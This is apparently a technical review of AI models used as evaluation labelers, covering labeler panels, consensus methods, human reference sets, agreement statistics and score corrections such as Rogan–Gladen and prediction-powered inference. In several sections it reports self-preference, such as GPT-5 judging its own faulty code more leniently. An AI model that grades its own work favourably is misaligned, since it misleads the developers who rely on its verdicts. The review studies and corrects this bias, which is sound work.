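| Arena100K | 400 | 0.234 | 0.245 | 0.233 | 0.232 |

Simple weighting clearly beat the best single labeler on RewardBench and LLMBar, but only barely on SummEval and Arena100K. The table with all seven labelers did worse than the best single labeler on SummEval and Arena100K. The selected panels averaged between 2.5 and 4.1 labelers. On Arena100K, which contains ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers, no method did much better than always predicting 50%.

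The table can be more accurate than a simple weighting when there are enough labels and the right answer depends on the combination of the labelers' verdicts. Zhu and colleagues created artificial data with this property, using six verdicts. With 16 labels, 77% of test items had a combination that did not appear in the labeled data. With 512 labels none did, and the table's error eventually fell from 0.224 to 0.061. No simple weighting could capture the pattern in the artificial data, but the real benchmarks showed little sign of such a pattern.

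The developer splits the human labels into three sets: one to rank the labelers, one to fit the weights and one to choose between the fitted panels. Zhu and colleagues suggest a ratio of 1:2:1, so 400 labels would be split into 100, 200 and 100. With few labels, they recommend starting with a strong single labeler, an average and one or two simple regressions, and adding complexity only if it improves results on the last set.

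Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping nearly all labelers, even weak ones. The method weights each labeler by its estimated accuracy, then uses human labels to fit a curve that turns the combined score into a probability. Its main measure is log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.69. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 labelers scored 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. On the original RewardBench, the full panel reached 0.01 with 75 human labels, while the five most accurate needed more than 300.

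These results are probably an artefact. On JudgeBench, a majority vote was right on 70.4% of pairs before the curve was applied and on 100% afterwards. Such a curve can stretch the scale and move the cut-off between the two answers, but it has no information about which verdicts were wrong. Most likely, the data coded the correct answer the same way nearly every time, so the curve learned to give that answer regardless of the verdicts. If so, the 75 labels show only how quickly the curve learned a constant, not how many labels a real panel needs. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by including every pair in both orders, so a constant answer would be right only half the time.

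In Li's results without the curve, smaller panels were more accurate. A weighted vote of all 38 labelers on JudgeBench was right on 73.9% of pairs, and the top three were right on 80.3%. On RewardBench the figures were 93.6% and 95.7%. Li also proves that an extra labeler can't make the best possible prediction worse if its error pattern is known exactly, since developers can ignore useless verdicts. In practice, developers have to estimate that pattern from a limited number of labels, and each extra labeler gives them more to estimate.

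### Using consensus in place of human labels

Several methods try to correct labelers without human labels by treating the panel's consensus as the standard. The oldest, the Dawid–Skene method of 1979, estimates each labeler's reliability from how well its verdicts match those of the others. When several labelers make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look reliable. In Kohli's tests, the method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, and barely changed it on the other two tasks.

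*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses consensus to reduce self-preference. Ten models answered the same prompts and, as labelers, compared one another's answers, which gave each labeler its own ranking of the ten. A small neural network adjusted how much each verdict counted, based partly on how closely the answers resembled the labeler's own. Training pushed every labeler's ratings towards the average of all ten.

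After the adjustment, disagreement between the labelers on 100 new prompts fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. But averaging the ten unadjusted labelers gave a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who has already run all ten would do better to average them. The adjustment could still help someone who wants to train it once with a full panel and then run a single labeler. All these correlations are rough because there were only ten models to rank.

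Zhang and colleagues also removed the information about each labeler's own answer. The labelers then agreed even more, with disagreement down by 66.2%, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, below its starting value. Agreement between labelers is therefore not evidence that a correction has worked.

Consensus can't remove an error that the labelers share. Suppose three labelers overrate long answers by 2, 4 and 9 points, an average of 5. Moving each one halfway to the average changes these biases to 3.5, 4.5 and 7. The labelers now agree more closely, but the average bias is still 5 and the least biased labeler has become more biased. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the panel shares, such as a preference for long answers.

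The same limit applies to training a labeler on a panel's verdicts. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained labelers through polls among a group of models and report that these labelers outperformed those trained on annotated data. In the 2025 preprint, they described the accuracy as "comparable or even superior". Polling may well remove a model's favouritism towards itself, because the other models don't share it. But a poll can't distinguish a correct verdict from a mistake most of the group makes, so a labeler trained on the results learns both. Checking for such mistakes takes human labels, even if only a few hundred.

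### What each added labeler costs

Each added labeler means one more call per item, or two if it compares answers in both orders. SynthAVE's labelers, which wrote only short verdicts, made 267,246 calls for $290.50, or about $1.09 per labeler for every 1,000 items. The choice of model can affect cost much more than the number of labelers. In Plesner and colleagues' cost comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 was over 1,600 times as expensive as GPT oss 20B.

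Training multiplies these costs because the labeler has to grade every sampled answer. A run with 10,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt needs 80,000 grades. An extra labeler would add about $87 at SynthAVE's average price and over $10,000 at Plesner and colleagues' price for Opus. Labelers can run in parallel, but each answer then has to wait for the slowest one.

A panel of three labelers that decides yes-or-no questions by majority vote can make fewer calls without losing accuracy. If the first two labelers agree, the third can't change the result, so it needs to run only when they disagree. If they disagree on 25% of items, the panel averages 2.25 calls per item instead of 3.

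Larger panels quickly become poor value. In Kohli's main test, going from five labelers to nine increased the number of calls by 80% but added only 0.22 effective votes. The money would usually be better spent on human labels, which researchers can use to identify the best labeler and find mistakes that the whole panel shares.

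## Collecting a human reference set

Human labels can serve as a standard only if they are sound themselves. Collecting them takes seven steps:

1. Define exactly what people are to judge.
2. Draw items at random from the outputs the labeler will score in practice.
3. Include every candidate model, and add extra items from groups known to be hard.
4. Hide who wrote each output and what any AI labeler said about it.
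5. Have several people label each item independently.
6. Settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance, and keep the original labels.
7. Keep part of the set private.

### Defining the task and drawing the items

The instructions should specify whether an item is a single answer or a pair, which quality to judge, which labels annotators can choose and what information they may use. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two annotators, a non-expert and a professional team, labelled the same 90 items and chose the same label only 41–44% of the time. Every pair of AI labelers agreed more closely than any AI labeler did with a human, so without the human labels, the AI labelers' consistency could have been mistaken for accuracy. The researchers now plan to use fewer labels, define each by conditions that annotators can check, and require a minimum level of agreement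 between humans before they test any AI labeler. A pilot with two or three people and about 50 items would reveal disagreement this large.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of checking a labeler on a convenience sample (whichever items are easy to obtain). Old benchmark questions may be simpler than users' real requests, which makes the labeler look more accurate than it is. Sampling real requests at random avoids this. Every candidate model should answer the same sampled prompts, because a labeler can judge one model's answers accurately but not another's.

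A random sample contains few rare cases. Suppose 500 of 10,000 medical answers mention a drug dose. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them, too few to estimate the labeler's error rate on such answers. The developer can instead randomly draw 100 answers with doses and 200 without, then weight each group's error rate by its share of the 10,000. If the labeler is wrong on 30 of the 100 and 10 of the 200, the unweighted error rate is 13.3%, but the weighted estimate for real use is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 5%, or 6.25%. The weighting is valid because the developer chose the sampling probabilities and so knows them exactly.

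### Hiding authors and AI verdicts

Annotators who recognise a model may judge its reputation instead of its answer. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files that experts compared. The text still contained clues, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. The researchers left these clues in because editing the text would have changed the work being tested. Asking annotators afterwards to guess the author is an easy way to check whether the blinding worked.

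Showing annotators an AI verdict does more damage. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had people tag 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19, with five people per quote. Some groups also saw the tags that GPT-4 had suggested:

| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that most annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
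| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes tagged "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The human reference labels had moved closer to GPT-4's tags, which were the same throughout. Annotators who see the same suggestions also agree more with each other, so measuring their agreement would make the contaminated labels look better. The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

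AI suggestions can still improve human work. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a study in which translation ratings improved when raters started from error marks made by a good AI system. However, a minority of raters kept around 80% of the false marks that the researchers planted. Starting from AI suggestions may suit a team that wants better training data, but the team can't use the resulting ratings to fairly test the system that made the suggestions.

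### Labelling each item several times

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey that sorted research papers into categories, required its 32 annotators to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before they began. Two annotators then labelled each paper, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on the main category 89.8% of the time. This is the figure to report, because no disagreement remains after the third annotator has settled every dispute. A qualifying test can also teach annotators to repeat the organisers' mistakes if its answer key contains them.

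*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more annotators per item. The Decoder reports that the usual three to five annotators are often too few. A majority label calls for many items with fewer annotators each, but measuring the spread of opinion takes many more annotators per item and so leaves room for fewer items. When a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), also accounted for separate groups of annotators with their own habits, the best number per item on a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20. These results come from subjective tasks. For checkable facts, two annotators may be enough, with a third to settle disputes.

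Keeping part of the set private protects the final test. Once developers have tuned a labeler's prompt on some items, the labeler's accuracy on those items no longer predicts its accuracy on others. Published items can also end up in the training data of future models. OpenAI, for example, released only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators, A and B, mark 200 answers as pass or fail:

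| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| A fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

Their raw agreement is 182/200, or 91%. That sounds high, but someone who passed every answer without reading it would agree with A 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotator A passes 90% of answers and annotator B passes 89%, so by chance they would agree on 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11, or 81.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or 0.52, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is modest because the annotators often disagreed about which answers failed. At least one of them failed 30 answers, but both failed only 12 of those. If each annotator had failed half of the answers, the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

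The same effect appears in real data from *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), in which three people graded the relevance of engineering documents. Two pairs of graders had almost the same raw agreement, 76.7% and 77.2%, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, comparing kappas between datasets also requires the raw agreement and the full table of labels.

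On rating scales, a near miss is less serious than a large error. Quadratically weighted kappa counts a gap of two points as four times as bad as a gap of one. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used it on 200 conversations in which one person offered another emotional support. Three experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the conversations on 21 dimensions in total. Agreement between Gemini and the experts' median rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.86:

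| Dimension | Agreement between pairs of experts | Agreement between Gemini and the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 |
| Practical advice | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Validating emotions | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 |
| Relevance | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 |

The median over all 21 dimensions was 0.60, which looks respectable. Yet a developer who relied on it to find replies that dismiss someone's feelings would be using a labeler that is barely better than chance at that task. The experts agreed best on things they could point to in the text, such as questions or advice, and less well when they had to infer what a speaker understood or intended. (Gemini's figures have a slight advantage, because the median of three experts is less noisy than a single expert's rating.)

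F1 scores can also mislead, because they depend on how the rating scale is divided into categories. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert's ratings with crowd workers' ratings of how "accepted" a reply would make someone feel. F1 was 16.4 out of 100 on the seven-point scale. When they reduced the scale to two categories, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they placed the cut.

### Choosing a standard when people disagree

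Some disagreement comes from missing information. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer meets a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked context. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where the only difficulty was genuine medical uncertainty, about the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Giving annotators enough context is a sensible first step, but it won't remove most of the disagreement, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

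When people still disagree on a label, the developer has to choose a standard. A majority label suits questions with one right answer, where a dissenting vote is probably a mistake. It is less suitable for matters of taste or values, because it treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous vote. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates this with two comments that get the same majority label, although people lean much more clearly towards "toxic" on one of them. For questions of taste or values, the developer can instead use the whole distribution of answers as the standard and judge a labeler by how well it predicts the share of people who would choose each answer.

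The response format can distort that distribution. Suppose 30% of people consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it harmless and 40% find both answers reasonable. If everyone has to choose one answer, the same opinions can produce a 70% majority for either label, depending on which one the last group picks. A labeler that chooses differently from people in such cases will look wrong even if, given the option, it would also rate both answers as reasonable.

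*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting people mark every answer they find reasonable. A simpler version adds a "both are reasonable" option. The researchers tested five commercial models as toxicity labelers. The model selected by standard agreement measures performed 34% worse than the model selected by the researchers' own method.

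A third choice is a named group whose judgment matters most, such as physicians for drug safety. The choice of group can change the result. In Kumar and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 dimensions, often reading a dismissive reply as supportive. This suggests the experts are the better standard, but the people who received the support also rated it on nine dimensions, and on six of them their ratings were closer to the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than to the experts' (0.11). Crowd workers and recipients may both just rate generously. Even so, a labeler that matches experts on communication technique may not predict how a reply feels to the person who gets it.

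### Errors in the human labels

Annotators get tired, and even experts contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists saw the same breast biopsies twice. On borderline cases, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Developers can measure annotators' consistency by showing them a few items again later. Giving each annotator the items in a different random order keeps late, careless labels from being concentrated on the same items.

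Shared biases are harder to detect, because annotators who all prefer long or polished answers will agree with each other. One test is to include pairs of answers with the same content, where one has extra padding or formatting. If annotators consistently prefer the padded version, the instructions need to address length explicitly.

Some "human" labels may come from an AI model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. In an earlier study it cites, 34% of participants on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions. The surveyed researchers mostly spotted AI use by writing style and unusually fast completion. A label such as "A is better" has no writing style, which leaves speed as the main clue.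 Common precautions include warnings, attention checks and disabling copy-and-paste, but a determined worker can get around them.

Annotators who use AI for even some of their labels can badly distort a test. Suppose 34% of the human labels were copies of the AI labeler's verdicts and the rest agreed with it 80% of the time. Measured agreement would be 0.34 × 100% + 0.66 × 80%, or 86.8%, so the labeler's apparent error rate would fall by about a third, from 20% to 13.2%. For an important reference set, supervised sessions or annotators the developer knows are safer than an anonymous crowd.

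### The physician review of MedCalc-Bench

AI can also enter the reference labels when a benchmark's creators use it to write them. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Its creators used GPT-3.5 to match notes with questions, GPT-4 to extract the patient's values, and scripts to compute the answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked its 1,047 test labels in three stages:

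1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each label five times. At least four of the five reviews found a clinically important error in 279 labels (26.6%).
2. Gemini then calculated each answer five times from the note and question alone. The runs agreed well enough to give a new label for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than the permitted margin, and for another 66 Gemini concluded that no answer was possible. Together they make up 27.3% of the test set.
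3. Three physicians calculated the answers for 50 of the most disputed items, in most cases without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label on 37 items and with the original on 10.

The original errors had several causes. GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one note, and a script counted one part of a coma scale twice.

The physicians' results support the new labels, but the 27.3% is still mainly an AI estimate. If the original label was right in a fifth of the flagged cases, as in the physicians' sample, the error rate would be about 22%. It could be higher, since the 160 items on which Gemini's runs disagreed may contain more mistakes. Only one physician saw each item, so the study can't show how often two would have agreed. The physicians concentrated on disputed labels, so they would have missed any mistake that GPT-4 and Gemini both made. Adding a random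 sample of undisputed items to such a review would help catch those.

Faulty reference labels affect both evaluation and training. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, 16 to 23 points lower than against the corrected ones. Ye and colleagues also trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on the original labels and another on Gemini's. On the 50 items with physician answers, the copy trained on the original labels got 38.4% right and the copy trained on Gemini's got 51.9%. The gap is unusually large because these items were chosen for their disagreement; on three other medical test sets, it was only about one point.

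### How developers check their labelers

Anthropic's tool Bloom generates test conversations, and an AI labeler scores each one from 1 to 10 for how strongly a model shows a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) scored 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared these scores with those of 11 AI labelers. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. The researchers had refined the prompts using these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both an advantage.

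With 40 conversations, the 95% interval for the rank correlation of 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Each behaviour had only three or four conversations, so the labeler could be poor at scoring one behaviour without the correlation revealing it. Rank correlation also ignores constant errors. A labeler that scored every conversation two points too low could still get a perfect 1, but Bloom would undercount bad behaviour because it counts scores of 7 or more. The researchers therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus agreed with people best on low and high scores.

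The HealthBench check is far larger and uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1, the benchmark's original labeler, scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

By this measure, the two labelers are almost interchangeable. But when Gemma graded the model gpt-oss-120b, its scores were higher than those OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader, by 6.9 points on the full benchmark and 11.6 on the hard questions. The gap varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant from Gemma's scores would not correct them.

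OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so the grader's margin above chance was roughly three-quarters of the experts' margin. The grader agreed with experts less often when it judged OpenAI's own more capable models. The researchers link this to self-preference, although the experts also agreed with each other less about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell apart from a professional's.

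### What human labels cost

Crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study spent 54 to 72 seconds on each quote when they saw no AI suggestions. But the average session, including instructions and a survey, took 35 minutes for about 20 quotes, or 105 seconds per label. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, each label costs about 44 cents before platform fees.

Expert labels on complex work cost far more. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work for the first time, at a cost of about $86. Patwardhan and colleagues based that cost on median wages, so hiring people this experienced probably costs more.

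| | Crowd workers, short quotes | Experts, professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 1.75 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Cost per label | $0.44 | $86 |
| People per item | 5 | 3 |
| Total time for 200 items | 29 hours | 1,090 hours |
| Total cost for 200 items | $440 | $51,600 |

Cheap labels are only useful if the annotators are better judges than the AI labeler. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the crowd's median agreement with experts was 0.33, compared with 0.60 for Gemini. Correcting Gemini with those crowd labels would probably have made it agree less with the experts. For a task like that, a small set of expert labels is a better use of money than a large set of crowd labels.

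## Correcting evaluation scores with human labels

A developer can use calibration labels, which are human labels on outputs the AI labeler has also judged, to correct the labeler's average over thousands of other outputs. One method adjusts the average to account for the labeler's error rates. The other adds the average difference between the human and AI labels (human minus AI) to the labeler's average. Both methods correct a model's overall score but not individual verdicts, so training on AI labels needs other corrections.

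### Inverting the labeler's error rates

Suppose people would pass a share θ of a model's answers. The AI labeler passes good answers with probability q₁ (its sensitivity) and rejects bad ones with probability q₀ (its specificity). Its raw score p counts the good answers it rightly passes and the bad answers it wrongly passes:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

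In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI labelers.

If a labeler with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. We can check this with 100 answers, 50 of them good. The labeler passes 45 of the good answers and 15 of the bad ones, for a total of 60.

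This labeler would give 30% to a model that is always wrong and 90% to one that is always right. It overrates models whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above. A true gap of 10 points between two models shows up as 6 points, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true gap.

The divisor, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. Dividing by J magnifies chance errors in the raw score, by a factor of 1.7 when J is 0.6 and 5 when J is 0.2. The corrected score can also fall below 0% or above 100%. For example, a raw score of 25% from the labeler above gives −8%, which the developer would report as zero.

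In practice, q₀ and q₁ are also estimates, and Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for the error in both. They simulated this labeler with 1,000 AI-judged answers and 200 calibration labels. Their 95% interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of θ. They also used a random 10% of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on the rest. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested.

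The method also works for rating scales, but the developer has to estimate more probabilities. With six possible ratings, the developer needs to know how often the labeler gives each rating for each true rating, which takes 36 probabilities instead of four.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the error rates. It takes the AI labeler's average over the large set and adds the average human-minus-AI difference from the calibration set. Suppose people and the labeler both judge 20 answers:

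| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| People fail | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

People pass 50% of these answers and the AI passes 60%, so the average difference is −10 points. If the AI passes 62% of another 1,000 answers from the same model, the corrected score is 62 − 10, or 52%.

The same calculation can be written as the human average plus the amount by which the AI average differs between the two sets: 50 + (62 − 60). The tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies that last difference by a weight λ:

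corrected score = human average + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the calibration set)

The best λ depends on how well the AI's labels predict the human labels. In the table, people passed 9 of the 12 answers that the AI passed (75%) and 1 of the 8 that it failed (12.5%). Each extra AI pass therefore predicts only about 0.625 more human passes. Multiplying 0.625 by the share of answers that only the AI labeled, 1,000/1,020, gives a λ of 0.61, which makes the corrected score 51.2%. If the AI were guessing, the two percentages would be about equal, λ would be near zero, and the corrected score would be close to the human average.

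The Rogan–Gladen correction turns out to fit the same formula, with λ equal to 1/J. The last column gives the expected variance in this example when the calibration answers are a random sample:

| Method | λ | Corrected score | Variance (human labels alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.61 | 51.2% | 0.63 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1 | 52.0% | 0.78 |
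| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 53.3% | 1.72 |

### When the calibration data differ from the test data

The methods handle those 2 extra points differently. If the 20 answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, the difference is due to chance, and it makes sense to shrink it. If the 20 answers came from an earlier model or another benchmark, the new answers may really be better. In that case the difference needs to be enlarged, because a real improvement of 1 point raises this labeler's score by only 0.6.

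Using the wrong method can bias the corrected score. Suppose a developer built the calibration set to study mistakes, so only 25% of its answers are good, compared with 50% of the test answers. The labeler passes 45% of the calibration answers and 60% of the test answers. Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct 50%, but basic prediction-powered inference gives 40% and the tuned version 32%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased as the share of good calibration answers changed.

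That protection holds only if the labeler's error rates stay the same. If the labeler is lenient towards long answers and the test answers are longer than those used to estimate its specificity, that estimate no longer applies. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and combining the results.

| | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
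|---|---|---|
| Calibration answers | Can contain a different share of good answers | Must be a random sample of the answers being scored |
| Labeler's error rates | Must be the same in both sets | Can vary from answer to answer |
| Type of score | Pass or fail, or a few categories | Any number |
| Very weak labeler | Unstable | Tuned version falls back on the human labels |

A developer who deliberately sampled some types of answers more often can still use prediction-powered inference by weighting the sampled answers according to their known sampling probabilities. For most evaluations, the best choice is to label a fresh random sample and use the tuned version of this method. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when the only available human labels come from an older or deliberately unbalanced set.

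Both methods also need calibration answers that the developer hasn't used to tune the labeler's prompt.

### Which correction is most precise

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods under random sampling. They proved that for pass-or-fail labels and large samples, tuned prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance any standard method can reach. The basic version has higher variance and Rogan–Gladen the highest, as in the example above. Maximum likelihood, which finds the true score and error rates that make all the observed labels most probable, has the same variance as the tuned version.

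They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as labelers and 10% of the votes for calibration. The tuned intervals were about a third as wide as the Rogan–Gladen ones, and both contained the true win rate about as often as intended or more often. But the 41 to 49 human calibration votes alone would have given slightly narrower intervals than any of the corrections, because the labelers were too weak to add much (J between 0.14 and 0.46).

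A correction removes bias, but it can't make an uninformative labeler useful. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven labelers they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark for labelers.

With few human labels, the estimated error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the human labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each rate and restricts the maximum likelihood estimate to that interval. For a labeler that passed 9 of 10 good answers, the estimated sensitivity would have to lie between about 71% and 94%.

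This method accepts a small bias in exchange for lower variance. On toxicity and safety datasets, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the other unstratified methods, about the same gain as collecting 10% more human labels. Grouping the answers by the labeler's confidence and using separate error rates for each group cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels, since with many the variance is already small and any bias from a badly placed interval matters more.

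### Why self-preference defeats a pooled correction

Calibrating the labeler once and applying the same correction to every candidate requires fewer human labels, but it fails if the labeler makes different errors on different candidates. Self-preference causes such differences. GPT-5, for example, was far more lenient towards its own faulty code than towards other models' faulty code.

Here is an invented illustration. Two models each get 50% of answers right, and the labeler's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for a stranger's answers but 0.6 for its own, so it passes 60% of the stranger's answers and 65% of its own. The developer pools equal numbers of calibration labels from both models and gets a specificity of 0.65:

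| Score | Stranger | Labeler's own model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Raw AI score | 60% | 65% | 5 |
| Inverting pooled error rates | 45.5% | 54.5% | 9.1 |
| Adding the pooled average difference | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5 |
| Separate correction for each model | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Inverting the pooled rates nearly doubles the false gap because it divides every gap by J, which is 0.55, whether the gap comes from quality or from bias. Adding the pooled average difference lowers both scores by 12.5 points, so the gap stays the same. Tuning would shrink the gap to about 3 points. More pooled labels would not help, because they would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

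*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this problem grows in proportion to 1/J for any method that shares calibration between models. In one simulation, the true gap between two models was 5 points, and J was 0.3 for one of them. Once J reached 0.6 for the other, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction gave an estimate further from the true gap than the raw scores did.

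Fiedler also tested two labelers on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to exam questions with a known answer key:

| Subject | Labeler | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, the differences were large enough for a shared correction to rank the wrong model first with apparent confidence. The Gemma labeler was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, but most of this difference probably came from the answers themselves rather than from family preference, because Mistral Large, which has no known link to either model, showed almost the same difference. Using a labeler from an outside family therefore doesn't make a shared correction safe.

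Each candidate needs its own random sample of calibration labels. When the candidates answer the same prompts, people should label every candidate's answer to the same sampled prompts, because this makes the comparison more precise.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a compromise that needs fewer labels. The developer calibrates the correction once, then uses a small labelled sample from each candidate to test whether it is still right on average. If not, the developer recalibrates or reports no score for that candidate. In their experiment, the test flagged a deliberately unhelpful model whose corrected score was off by 0.31. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment provides little evidence of agreement with people.

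A small sample can catch an error that large, but it will usually miss the smaller errors that self-preference causes. In the illustration, the pooled average correction is off by 2.5 points for each model, and detecting that reliably would take nearly 4,000 human labels per model. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence when two candidates are close.

Another approach corrects for many groups of answers at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats family preference as overconfidence in answers from the labeler's own family. Its method adjusts the labeler's confidence for that group and others, including some that nobody has specified. On pairwise benchmarks, the method reduced the bias and made the labeler's predictions more accurate.

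### A correction for feedback on student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) corrects AI labels on a task where labelers approve nearly everything. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback. Most labelers recognised over 96% of valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. These rates put J (the sum of the two rates minus 1) near 0.2, so inverting one labeler's error rates to correct the scores would magnify chance errors about fivefold.

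The researchers instead fitted all 14 labelers together. Each labeler's pass rate for each model gives one equation of the kind Rogan and Gladen used, for a total of 196. The 42 unknowns are the 14 models' true scores and the 14 labelers' sensitivities and specificities. Without human labels, the fit can't distinguish good feedback from lenient labelers, and its maximum error was 15.8 percentage points. Human labels for some of the models determine the labelers' error rates.

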